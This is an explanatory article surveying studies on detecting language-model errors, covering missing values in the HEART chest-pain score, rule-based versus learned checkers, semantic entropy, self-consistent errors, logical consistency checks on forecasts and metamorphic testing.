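When software fills in a missing value with a normal one, a range rule can't detect the error. This can affect decisions based on the HEART score, which emergency doctors use to assess chest pain. The score gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, and 7 or more high.

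Suppose the doctor's note supports 2 points but contains no troponin result. If the software assumes a normal troponin, the total stays at 2 and the patient counts as low risk. If it treats troponin as unknown, the total could be from 2 to 4, which includes both low and moderate risk, so somebody has to find the result. If the other four items added up to 0 points, the total could be at most 2. The patient would be at low risk whatever the troponin result, and nobody would need to look for it.

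*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested ways of handling missing values on 1,200 invented emergency cases, 200 for each of six risk scores and similar calculators. One language model wrote the notes, leaving out each value with a probability of 30%. A second, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each note and marked every finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated the lowest and highest possible scores and requested from a simulated clinician only the values that could change the risk category. The paper compared this method with requesting every missing value and with assuming that missing values were normal.

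| | Missing treated as normal | Bounds on the score | Every missing value requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 91.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Category too low (under-triage) | 8.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Answered before the facts settled the category | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions per case | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.78 |

Treating missing values as normal under-triaged about 102 of the 1,200 patients, compared with about one when the code carried bounds. Every version of the software already rejected implausible values, but this didn't help because a missing troponin filled in as normal lies inside any sensible range. It would also pass a change rule if the patient's last troponin was normal. The software needs to record where each value came from. In this study, the language model had to support each finding with an exact quotation from the note, and the code changed any finding without one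 to "unknown".

Overall accuracy can hide under-triage. In a harder test, the simulated clinician couldn't answer 10% of the questions and answered 5% wrongly. The correct-category rate was 88.0% with missing values treated as normal and 87.0% with bounds, because the study counted undecided cases as wrong. But under-triage was 8.4% with the first method and 0.3% with the second. A drawback of bounds is that the software put roughly 10% to 13% of patients in too high a category when it couldn't get an answer and assigned the highest risk still possible.

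The 8.5% figure depends on how much information is missing, and Vera Zúñiga deliberately made half the cases impossible to settle from the note alone. In separate tests with a natural mix of cases and perfect reading of the notes, assuming normal values gave the correct category 96% of the time when 10% of values were missing, and 82% when half were. Results may be worse with real notes. Only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to settle the category, and treating missing values as normal gave the correct category for 69%. For HEART, the figures were 13% and 22%. The true answer also fell outside the calculated bounds in 5% to 7% of reports, because the language model had misread them.

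A stronger model can also avoid this error without written code. Claude Opus 5.5, which read the notes and asked its own questions, chose the correct category in 99.6% of cases and under-triaged 0.1%. With the unreliable clinician, however, it answered too early in 2.7% of cases, while the code never did.

### Written rules and learned checkers

A written rule has to recognise a claim before it can test it, and people can word the same claim in many ways. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) measured how much this matters by comparing two kinds of checker. One was a set of rules that searched for keywords and nearby words of negation or doubt, and the other was a small language model trained on 1,816 examples. Each checker received a written report and an image classifier's scores of the X-ray for nine findings, such as fluid around the lungs. It had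 to flag any disagreement between the two, such as a high score for fluid when the report described none.

The test contained 131 groups of four pairs. Each group combined two reports with two sets of scores, so that every report and every set of scores appeared once in a matching pair and once in a mismatched pair. A checker that used only the report or only the scores would therefore be right half the time.

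| | Written rules | Trained checker |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs classified correctly | 80.5% | 98.5% |
| Detection rate | 85.5% | 97.7% |
| False alarm rate | 24.4% | 0.6% |
| Correct when a high-scoring finding was missing or denied | 98.2% | 97.4% |

The rules did as well as the trained checker when the report omitted or denied a finding. They did worse when it affirmed one, and worst when the wording was uncertain (64.7% correct). In a phrase such as "no evidence of consolidation, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", the "no" applies to all three findings, but a rule that looks only at nearby words may miss that it applies to the last. The difference in false alarms would matter most in practice. If 1 report in 20 disagreed with the scores, then at the rates in the table, about 16% of the rules' flags would be correct, compared with about 90% of the trained checker's.

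That comparison probably makes the trained checker look better than it is. The correct answers used for training and testing came from another set of rules, and no clinician verified them. The first version of the trained checker scored only 51% to 59%, below the written rules. Cheng and colleagues revised the training after seeing those results, although they used separate data to choose among the new versions. A flag shows only that the report and the image scores disagree, and either could be wrong. Trained checkers can be much less precise on other tasks. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only 45% to 51% of the claims that a trained checker rejected were false.

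Written rules are easier to inspect than trained checkers. When an output breaks a rule, the software can show the reviewer the exact condition and values involved. A trained checker can flag a specific finding, but the basis for its decision is spread across millions of learned weights. Some systems combine the two, using rules for structured data and a language model for text. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes one for medical bills. Code checks that each billing code exists, that the quantity is within its limit and that no two codes exclude each other. A language model then assesses whether the doctor's notes support each item, and must quote the supporting words. If the quotation isn't in the notes, the software won't approve the item.

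Hölter and colleagues compared this system with a language model alone on 36 invented cases. Two of the four models were right more often within the system, and the other two were right more often alone. One model wrongly approved 14 bills alone but only 5 within the system. Another was right in 35 cases alone and 28 within the system. Listing the details that each billing code required helped all four models notice missing information. The quotation check confirms that the words are in the notes, but not that they justify the charge.

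Rule-based and learned checkers both need upkeep. In the price catalogue that Hölter and colleagues invented, the maximum number of blood samples rises from two to three on 1 January 2025, so the software must apply the limit in force on the date of treatment. A rule with the old limit would reject correct bills, but updating it would take only one line. A learned checker may need new examples and retraining, and Cheng and colleagues warn that replacing their image classifier would mean retesting the thresholds and the checker.

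Rules can also block valid claims that nobody anticipated when writing them. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) put 11 written rules between six AI agents and a simulated hospital record. The rules blocked 196 actions, but only 71 would have been errors. Half of the unnecessary blocks came from a single rule that rejected any claim about status if nobody had written a check for it.

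### Where free text gives a rule nothing to test

The rules in the radiology experiment could check whether a cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right patient, but not whether its content was true. In one scenario, a letter from another hospital placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side. An agent that copied the mistake and cited the letter would satisfy every rule about sources.

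Eminovic and colleagues found serious errors in 19.4% of attempts without the rules and 16.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a language model as a reviewer lowered the rate to 13.2%. A serious error remained in 24% of attempts where at least one action was justifiably blocked, for example because the agent removed the sentence that had failed and resubmitted the rest.

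*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) separates questions that a lookup or arithmetic can settle from those that need a person or a model. The first group includes totals, dates and whether a cited paper exists. The second includes whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, along with most explanations, judgements and recommendations. These have no range or previous value to check against, and often no matching entry in the record.

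The invented patient's summary contains one such claim, that her potassium rose "probably because of her new blood-pressure tablet". Software could confirm that a doctor prescribed the tablet, that she took it before Wednesday and that drugs of its type can raise potassium. Even if all three were true, the explanation would be wrong, because the extra potassium came from the additive in another blood tube.

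## Experiments that ask a model the same question repeatedly

If neither a rule nor the record can settle a claim, software can ask the model again and compare the answers. Laboratories do something similar when they measure the same tube twice, which can expose an air bubble but not a mislabelled tube. A language model that is guessing spreads its probability over several answers, so repeated samples tend to differ, and disagreement between them is a warning. Like the laboratory's repeat test, this method can't reveal an error that comes out the same every time.

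### Semantic entropy

Suppose software asks a model ten times why the invented patient's potassium rose. Semantic entropy measures how widely the ten answers differ in meaning. The software can't just count different wordings, because a model can express one answer in many ways.

The method first sorts the ten answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "Her new tablet raised her potassium" and "The rise came from the tablet she had just started" entail each other. "A drug raised her potassium" follows from both but entails neither, so it goes in a different group. A language model, or a smaller model trained to recognise entailment, makes these judgements.

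The software then calculates the entropy of the groups' shares, where *p* is the share of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If the model names the tablet as the cause in six answers, her kidneys in three and a contaminated tube in one, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Calculating −p ln p for each share p gives 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to an entropy of 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30. The software flags the answer if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

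In this example, only the explanation that the model gave once is correct. The entropy indicates that the answers are unreliable but doesn't show which is right, and a majority vote would choose the tablet. If all ten answers had named the tablet as the cause, the check would have passed a wrong explanation.

### Early results

Manakul, Liusie and Gales published SelfCheckGPT, an early method of this kind, in 2023. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as sampling several responses and flagging sentences that the other samples contradict. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, also in 2023.

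In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested repeated questioning on a larger scale. They wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change by chance. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one.

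Researchers drew ten answers to each question from models ranging in size from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Averaged over 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the model's internal signals. The model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true scored 0.70.

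The grouping step caused some false alarms. A model asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were correct, but the year doesn't entail the exact date, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged the answer.

The method has also worked on a model in everyday use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small Apple model that runs on users' devices. A classifier that used only what a user can see in an answer had an AUROC of 0.55, little better than guessing. Answer length was the only signal requiring little computation that had any power, and it helped on mathematical questions but not on factual ones. Comparing five samples reliably separated wrong answers from right ones on both, but it takes more computation because the model has to answer several times.

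*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that more samples usually help. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, three samples will all give that answer 73% of the time, ten samples 35% and fifteen samples 21%. Taking only a few samples also makes a model look more consistent than it is. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of a batch of ten samples on average. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid this bias by choosing the most common answer from one batch and measuring its frequency in a second.

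### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues said their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how serious this limitation is. They generated one answer by having the model always pick the most likely next piece of text, then drew 15 more with some randomness. They classed an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise.

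They then tested four ways of detecting errors on two sets of trivia and science questions. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's estimate that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
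| Classifier trained on the model's internal signals | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and usually the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Some of this drop follows from how self-consistent errors are defined. If the same samples had been used both to identify these errors and to calculate the entropy, every such error would have scored 0, the least suspicious score possible. Each error could then at best tie with a correct answer, and since AUROC counts a tie as half, the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.5. The other methods don't compare samples, so their lower AUROCs on self-consistent errors are better evidence that these errors are hard to detect. Even the trained classifier did worse on them, although adding internal signals from another model helped.

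Self-consistent errors also matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining errors and are harder to detect. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 80 inconsistent errors and 20 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 20 of each. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones, its overall AUROC would be 0.81 for the small model and about 0.68 for the larger one.

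Rewording the question is another way to look for disagreement. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two open models the same factual questions in many wordings and with different sampling settings. With ten rewordings, at least one variation produced the correct answer for 62% of the questions that a model had first got wrong. For another 36%, every variation produced a confident wrong answer, though not necessarily the same one.

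When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know", that 36% fell to 4%, because the model expressed uncertainty at least once on most of these questions. Seven uncertainty-based detectors, some of which compare samples, missed an average of 50% of the few remaining errors, compared with 36% of the errors that rewording could correct. The detectors varied so much that this difference is only suggestive. Without the invitation, they missed about a third of each kind of error. These results suggest that a developer should first let the model admit uncertainty, which takes almost no effort, and then measure how many of the remaining errors a detector catches.

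### How much of the gap is circular

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on three sets of factual questions. They drew three answers to each question and kept the questions on which all three were wrong. They called an error a "ghost" if at least two of the wrong answers agreed, and "flickering" otherwise, and found the same split in all 12 combinations of model and question set. In one ghost error, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays. The same model's error was flickering when asked who composed *The Mission*, because it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors instead of Ennio Morricone.

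Disagreement between the answers separated flickering errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but for ghosts the AUROC was only 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues warn that this comparison is circular, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a measure of disagreement on the sorted groups, which almost guarantees a gap. The two measures were nearly interchangeable, with correlations between −0.94 and −1.00.

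To reduce the circularity, they kept the groups fixed and scored the errors in two other ways, by how many words the full responses shared and by how close the responses were in meaning. Neither score used the short answers that had determined the groups.

| What the score compares | Ghosts (AUROC) | Flickering errors (AUROC) | Gap within each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.34–0.55 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.35–0.46 |
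| Words in the full responses | 0.46–0.75 | 0.69–0.88 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Meaning of the full responses | 0.53–0.81 | 0.63–0.89 | 0.08–0.26 |

The gap shrank by roughly half or more but remained in all 12 settings. But the same three responses still determined both each error's group and its score. For one model, Darshan and colleagues drew 18 responses to each of 50 questions per set, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap was then about 0.3 on one question set and about 0.1 on another. On the third, it was 0.07 measured by shared words and 0.02 measured by meaning, too small to be convincing with so few questions.

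Another experiment looked within single responses instead of comparing samples. Two of the models were diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over many steps, so researchers can track how the probabilities change along the way. A detector trained on these changes also did worse on ghosts in all six tests, although the difference was statistically significant in only four. It still scored 0.60 to 0.79 on ghosts, so some repeated errors can be detected from information that the final answers don't contain.

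Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of errors for three of the models, but only 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream. When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, one model answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. The share also depends on how strictly the software matches answers. When Darshan and colleagues counted two answers as matching only if each entailed the other, the share ranged from 7% to 56%. A developer therefore has to measure it on their own system, using questions with known answers, rather than rely on another model's figure.

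### False claims that follow from earlier ones

A long answer creates another kind of consistent error, because the model writes each sentence as a continuation of what it has already written. Suppose a model writing the biography of an author born in 1835 happens to give the year as 1832. If the next sentence gives the author's age when a novel appeared in 1865, the model will probably write 33. Sampling that sentence again will keep producing 33, because the number follows from the earlier mistake. The entropy is therefore low even though the correct age is 30.

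Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers to factual questions, and another language model checked each claim against the web. Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in each run of consecutive false claims with the later ones. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims. In the smallest model, it fell from 0.37 to 0.26 nats. There were also nearly four times as many later claims (10,900) as first ones (2,858).

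To explain the drop, Chakrabarti compares the model with a stronger reference model. For each possible next piece of text,

disagreement = ln(probability under the model) − ln(probability under the reference model)

The mean squared disagreement equals the square of the mean disagreement plus its variance. Both terms depend on the reference model's probabilities. Semantic entropy uses only answers sampled from the model itself, so it can't measure how far those answers differ from what a better-informed model would write. If the model's continuations are equally predictable after a false sentence and a true one, the entropy is the same for both.

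The measurements fit this explanation. At the first false claim, the model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the reference model rose together. The uncertainty then halved within one token, typically a word or part of a word, while the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. The link between one false claim and the next was also stronger in larger models. In the smallest model, a claim that followed a false one was 1.08 times as likely to be false as a claim that followed a true one. In the largest, it was 1.71 times as likely.

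The 30% drop compares false claims only with other false claims, so it doesn't measure a loss in detection rate. If entropy also falls on true claims later in an answer, a lower threshold there could recover some of the missed detections. Asking about each claim separately, without showing the model its earlier text, might also help. In the biography example, the model would then have to recall the author's birth year again and might get it right, unless it had learned the wrong year.

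### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used small open models and short factual questions. Experiments on larger commercial models have had mixed results, and few of them measured how well semantic entropy itself detects errors.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, measured this for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Across eight question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. A score calculated from the word probabilities in a single response had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74 and took much less computation than sampling several responses. Across all ten models in the study, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers used another small language model to label which answers were wrong, so some of the labels may be incorrect, which would tend to lower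 every method's score.

Agreement was also a poor guide for GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model from 2025. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets and in 52% of all sets, so an answer with high agreement was only slightly more likely to be right. Agreement was a better guide for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was asked to work step by step. Its majority answer was wrong in 42% of all sets, but in only 28% of those with high agreement.

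Multiple-choice questions probably make agreement look less useful than it is, because a model may favour an option based on its position in the list. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. An exploratory test on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, also found confident agreement on wrong answers.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how this step affects the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. The study used two open models in which reasoning can be switched on or off, which avoids the differences in training that affect other comparisons of reasoning and ordinary models. On one set of mathematics problems, reasoning raised the probability from 30% to 49% in the larger model. The probability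 rose in all ten comparisons, and in all nine when Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. As with larger models in the study by Tan and colleagues, the models made fewer errors, but disagreement between answers was less likely to reveal the remaining ones.

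Leading models from 2025 still made some errors that disagreement could reveal. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from the American law school admission test. It describes their errors as typically identical in all five samples, but its counts for 1,037 practice questions are more encouraging. GPT-5 got about 28 questions wrong when it answered once, and a majority vote over five answers corrected 18 of them. The five answers were unanimous on about 93% of questions, so a reviewer who checked every disagreement would have read about 75 questions and found at least 18 errors. That is a detection rate of about 64% and a positive predictive value of about 24%, close to the value for the Shanghai laboratory's rules.

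Some 2026 models are inconsistent too. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) ran several models three times each on 25 engineering problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time. GPT-6 Sol solved 16 problems in all three runs, eight in only one or two, and one in none. Disagreement between runs could have exposed most of its failures, although the study didn't test this.

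In the same study, Claude Opus 5 was also given 30 problems that were impossible to solve. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a new round of tests that began about a day after the first. Samples drawn within a few minutes may therefore agree more closely than samples drawn on different days.

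## Experiments that ask a model logically related questions

Two of a language model's answers can contradict each other, like a direct bilirubin result that is higher than the total. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least 1% of the vote and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Either figure could be reasonable alone, but every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so at least one figure is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that software can find a faulty forecast before anyone knows the result. Repeating each question wouldn't reveal the conflict if the model gave the same two figures every time.

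### From chess to forecasts

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for AI systems that outperform people, because people can't reliably grade those systems' individual decisions. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program. When a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning, but in about 200 of 400,000 such tests the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In one position from a master-level game, the program estimated a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then estimated 0% after that move was played.

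GPT-4's forecasts conflicted far more often. When Fluri and colleagues asked for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, the sum differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 11% of pairs. Telling the model to write out the opposite question first and answer both cut that share to 3%, but the share of questions on which rewording moved the forecast by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5% to 17%. That increase is weak evidence of harm because it involved only about five of 104 questions, but the instruction clearly didn't fix the conflicts caused by rewording.

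### Measuring a conflict as a trader's profit

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten rules. The table shows four of them.

| Rule | Requirement | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability | 0.4 and 0.6 |
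| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more probable than B | A 0.5, B 0.4 |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but the forecast for both is 0.4 |

To score all ten rules on one scale, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market. Their arbitrage measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, whatever happens. In this market, a trader who moves the price of an event from p to q receives ln(q ÷ p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss. For a forecast *a* for an event and *b* for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

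profit = −2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, which gives a profit of about 0.01, or one cent. To earn it, the trader moves the two prices to 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the first price and gains 11.7 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 on the second.

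Paleka and colleagues chose 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.5 for its opposite would score 0, because they add up to 1. The measure is stricter near certainty, where a small change in probability means a large change in the odds. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, for example, add up to 0.9 and score 0.057.

### Consistency and later accuracy

The researchers took questions from prediction websites and wrote others from news articles. They used GPT-4o to turn these into sets of related questions, 500 for each rule. Most forecasters, built on models from 2024, answered all 5,000 sets. The reasoning model o1-mini failed more than half of its negation checks.

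The original questions concerned events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also measure accuracy. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation between conflicts and Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

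| Measure compared with the Brier score | Prediction websites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Only the conditional rule had a correlation with accuracy above 0.9, and only on one set of questions. On the news questions, forecasters that obeyed the negation rule were, if anything, less accurate. The ten rules together predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general knowledge test did, which suggests that much of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. A second measure of conflict, based on statistical tests, did better, with overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures are uncertain because they come from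 at most 15 forecasters. They are also correlations across forecasters, so they don't show that the forecasts a check flags are less accurate than the ones it passes.

### A forecaster adjusted to pass its checks

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. For each question, their software generated the opposite question, asked the model both, and replaced the forecast with the trader's price. A forecast of 0.5 would become 0.45 if the model gave the opposite question 0.6. They applied the adjustment up to four times, each time to the previous round's output, and also tried other rules. The table gives the share of checks failed on news questions after four rounds. The "both events" rule includes the requirement that two events together can't be more probable than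 either alone.

| | Original | Adjusted for negation | Adjusted for paraphrase | Adjusted for both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% |
| Both events | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% |
| Conditional probability | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 |

Each version learned to pass the checks used to adjust it, but didn't reliably improve on other checks. The version adjusted for negation was less accurate than the original and failed the "both events" check three times as often. The version adjusted for paraphrase was slightly more accurate, perhaps because it averaged several forecasts of the same event. Adjusting for negation also averages two forecasts, but models may handle negated questions less well. In Yuan and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 had a worse Brier score on negated questions (0.176) than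 on the originals (0.152), although both concern the same events.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy because the checks compare the answers with one another, not with real outcomes. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks while giving no information. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, which may help explain why that check tracked accuracy better.

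More informative answers can also all be wrong. Suppose a model accepts the invented patient's potassium of 7.4 as real. When asked separate questions, it might answer that a fresh sample would confirm the result, that her new tablet is the cause and that she needs treatment. These answers support one another, but they are all wrong because the tube was contaminated.

### Reconciling the forecasts of a newer model

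Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of removing conflicts from forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web. The test covered 1,587 questions from 2026, each with a group of related questions. The table shows changes from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. In nested questions, such as the two winning margins, one outcome implies the other.

| Method | Brier score | Conflicts on nested questions |
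|---|---|---|
| Smallest adjustment that removes every conflict | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Second model trained to revise forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| The same, trained without a penalty for conflicts | −9.7% | −37% |
| The same, with the penalty but without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |

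The two methods that removed every conflict either improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it. Dropping the penalty for conflicts left the trained model about as accurate, but hiding the reasoning removed most of its gain in accuracy. The reasoning contains evidence about the event, while a conflict is only a sign that something is wrong. The differences in accuracy among the trained model, the version without the penalty and the average of ten forecasts could be due to chance.

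The election example shows that removing a conflict can make a forecast less accurate. The smallest adjustment that removes the conflict changes the forecasts of 40% and 50% to 45% each. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it wrong.

### Asking the questions separately

A model can also avoid conflicts by answering related questions together. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether a scenario broke any rule in a set, and whether it broke each individual rule. The verdicts almost never conflicted when a model gave them all in one response, but every model was substantially inconsistent when it judged the individual rules in separate calls. Software that checks for conflicts should therefore ask each question in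 a new conversation, because a model can make its next answer match the earlier ones it can see.

The method used to obtain the probabilities also affects the results. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an average negation error of 0.122 when Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, stated its probabilities in words, and 0.293 when the researchers read them from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. A developer who changes this method may see more conflicts from the same model.

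### Tests built from transformed inputs

For many tasks, software can create the related question by changing the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer. For example, paraphrasing a film review shouldn't change whether it is favourable, and adding praise should make it more favourable. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and have used it on ordinary programs since 1998.

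Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 561,000 such tests on three older models, including GPT-4. On average, the model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests. The check flagged about 27% of these wrong answers and 17% of the correct ones. By the odds rule, a flag multiplies the odds that the original answer is wrong by only about 1.6. Wrong answers often pass because a model that misreads a sentence tends to misread its paraphrase too.

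A flag on a correct answer can still be useful, because the fault may lie in the answer to the changed input. Cho and colleagues read a sample of more than 900 flags and judged that 62% reflected a real fault in one of the two answers. The most common cause of the false flags was a bad change to the input. For example, one change was meant to add a harmless spelling mistake but turned "capital" into "apitpul", which could reasonably change the answer. Changes based on formal logic are less prone to this problem. *LGMT* (2026) tested six models with 20 kinds of these changes and still found inconsistent answers, and an audit suggested that few of its flags were false.

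Transformed inputs have worked better on code, because software can run two programs on the same input and compare the results exactly. *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (2024) had GPT-4 write programs from the original and reworded versions of 164 tasks, and flagged the original program if its results conflicted with those of the others. The check caught 18 of 24 wrong programs and flagged 12 of 140 correct ones, so 60% of its flags were right. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a related measure of disagreement identified about two-thirds of wrong programs with no false alarms.

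### Consistent mistakes in law and medicine

In law, the correct decision is often disputed, but some pairs of decisions are indefensible. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, then made each record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The other 95% of cases passed, but this doesn't mean the bail decisions were right, because a model that refused bail to everyone would also have passed every time.

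*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on contract review, varying the amount and order of the output requested. Two models gave the correct label in all twelve responses for 21 of 30 items. The paper counts these items separately from those that got the same wrong label every time, since both are equally consistent.

The medical evidence suggests that choosing the most consistent model could even lead to more mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. They compared the results with a set of medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for medical exam scores.

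Much of this association came from one test, in which a model wrote a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then assessed it. A model that accepts incomplete explanations may also leave out safety warnings when it advises a patient, and its own review wouldn't catch the omission. The study covered only ten models and had no experimental control, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict the number of mistakes on that concept, so a reviewer couldn't use these scores to decide which answers to check.

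## Experiments that use a second model as the checker

A laboratory that doubts one analyser can run the sample on another. If the two machines use different methods, the second reading may expose a calibration fault, or a drug that interferes with only one of the methods. Like a repeat test, the second reading won't expose a mislabelled or contaminated tube. Checking with a second language model has the same weakness if both models read the same faulty record. Models from different companies may also share misconceptions because their training data overlap.

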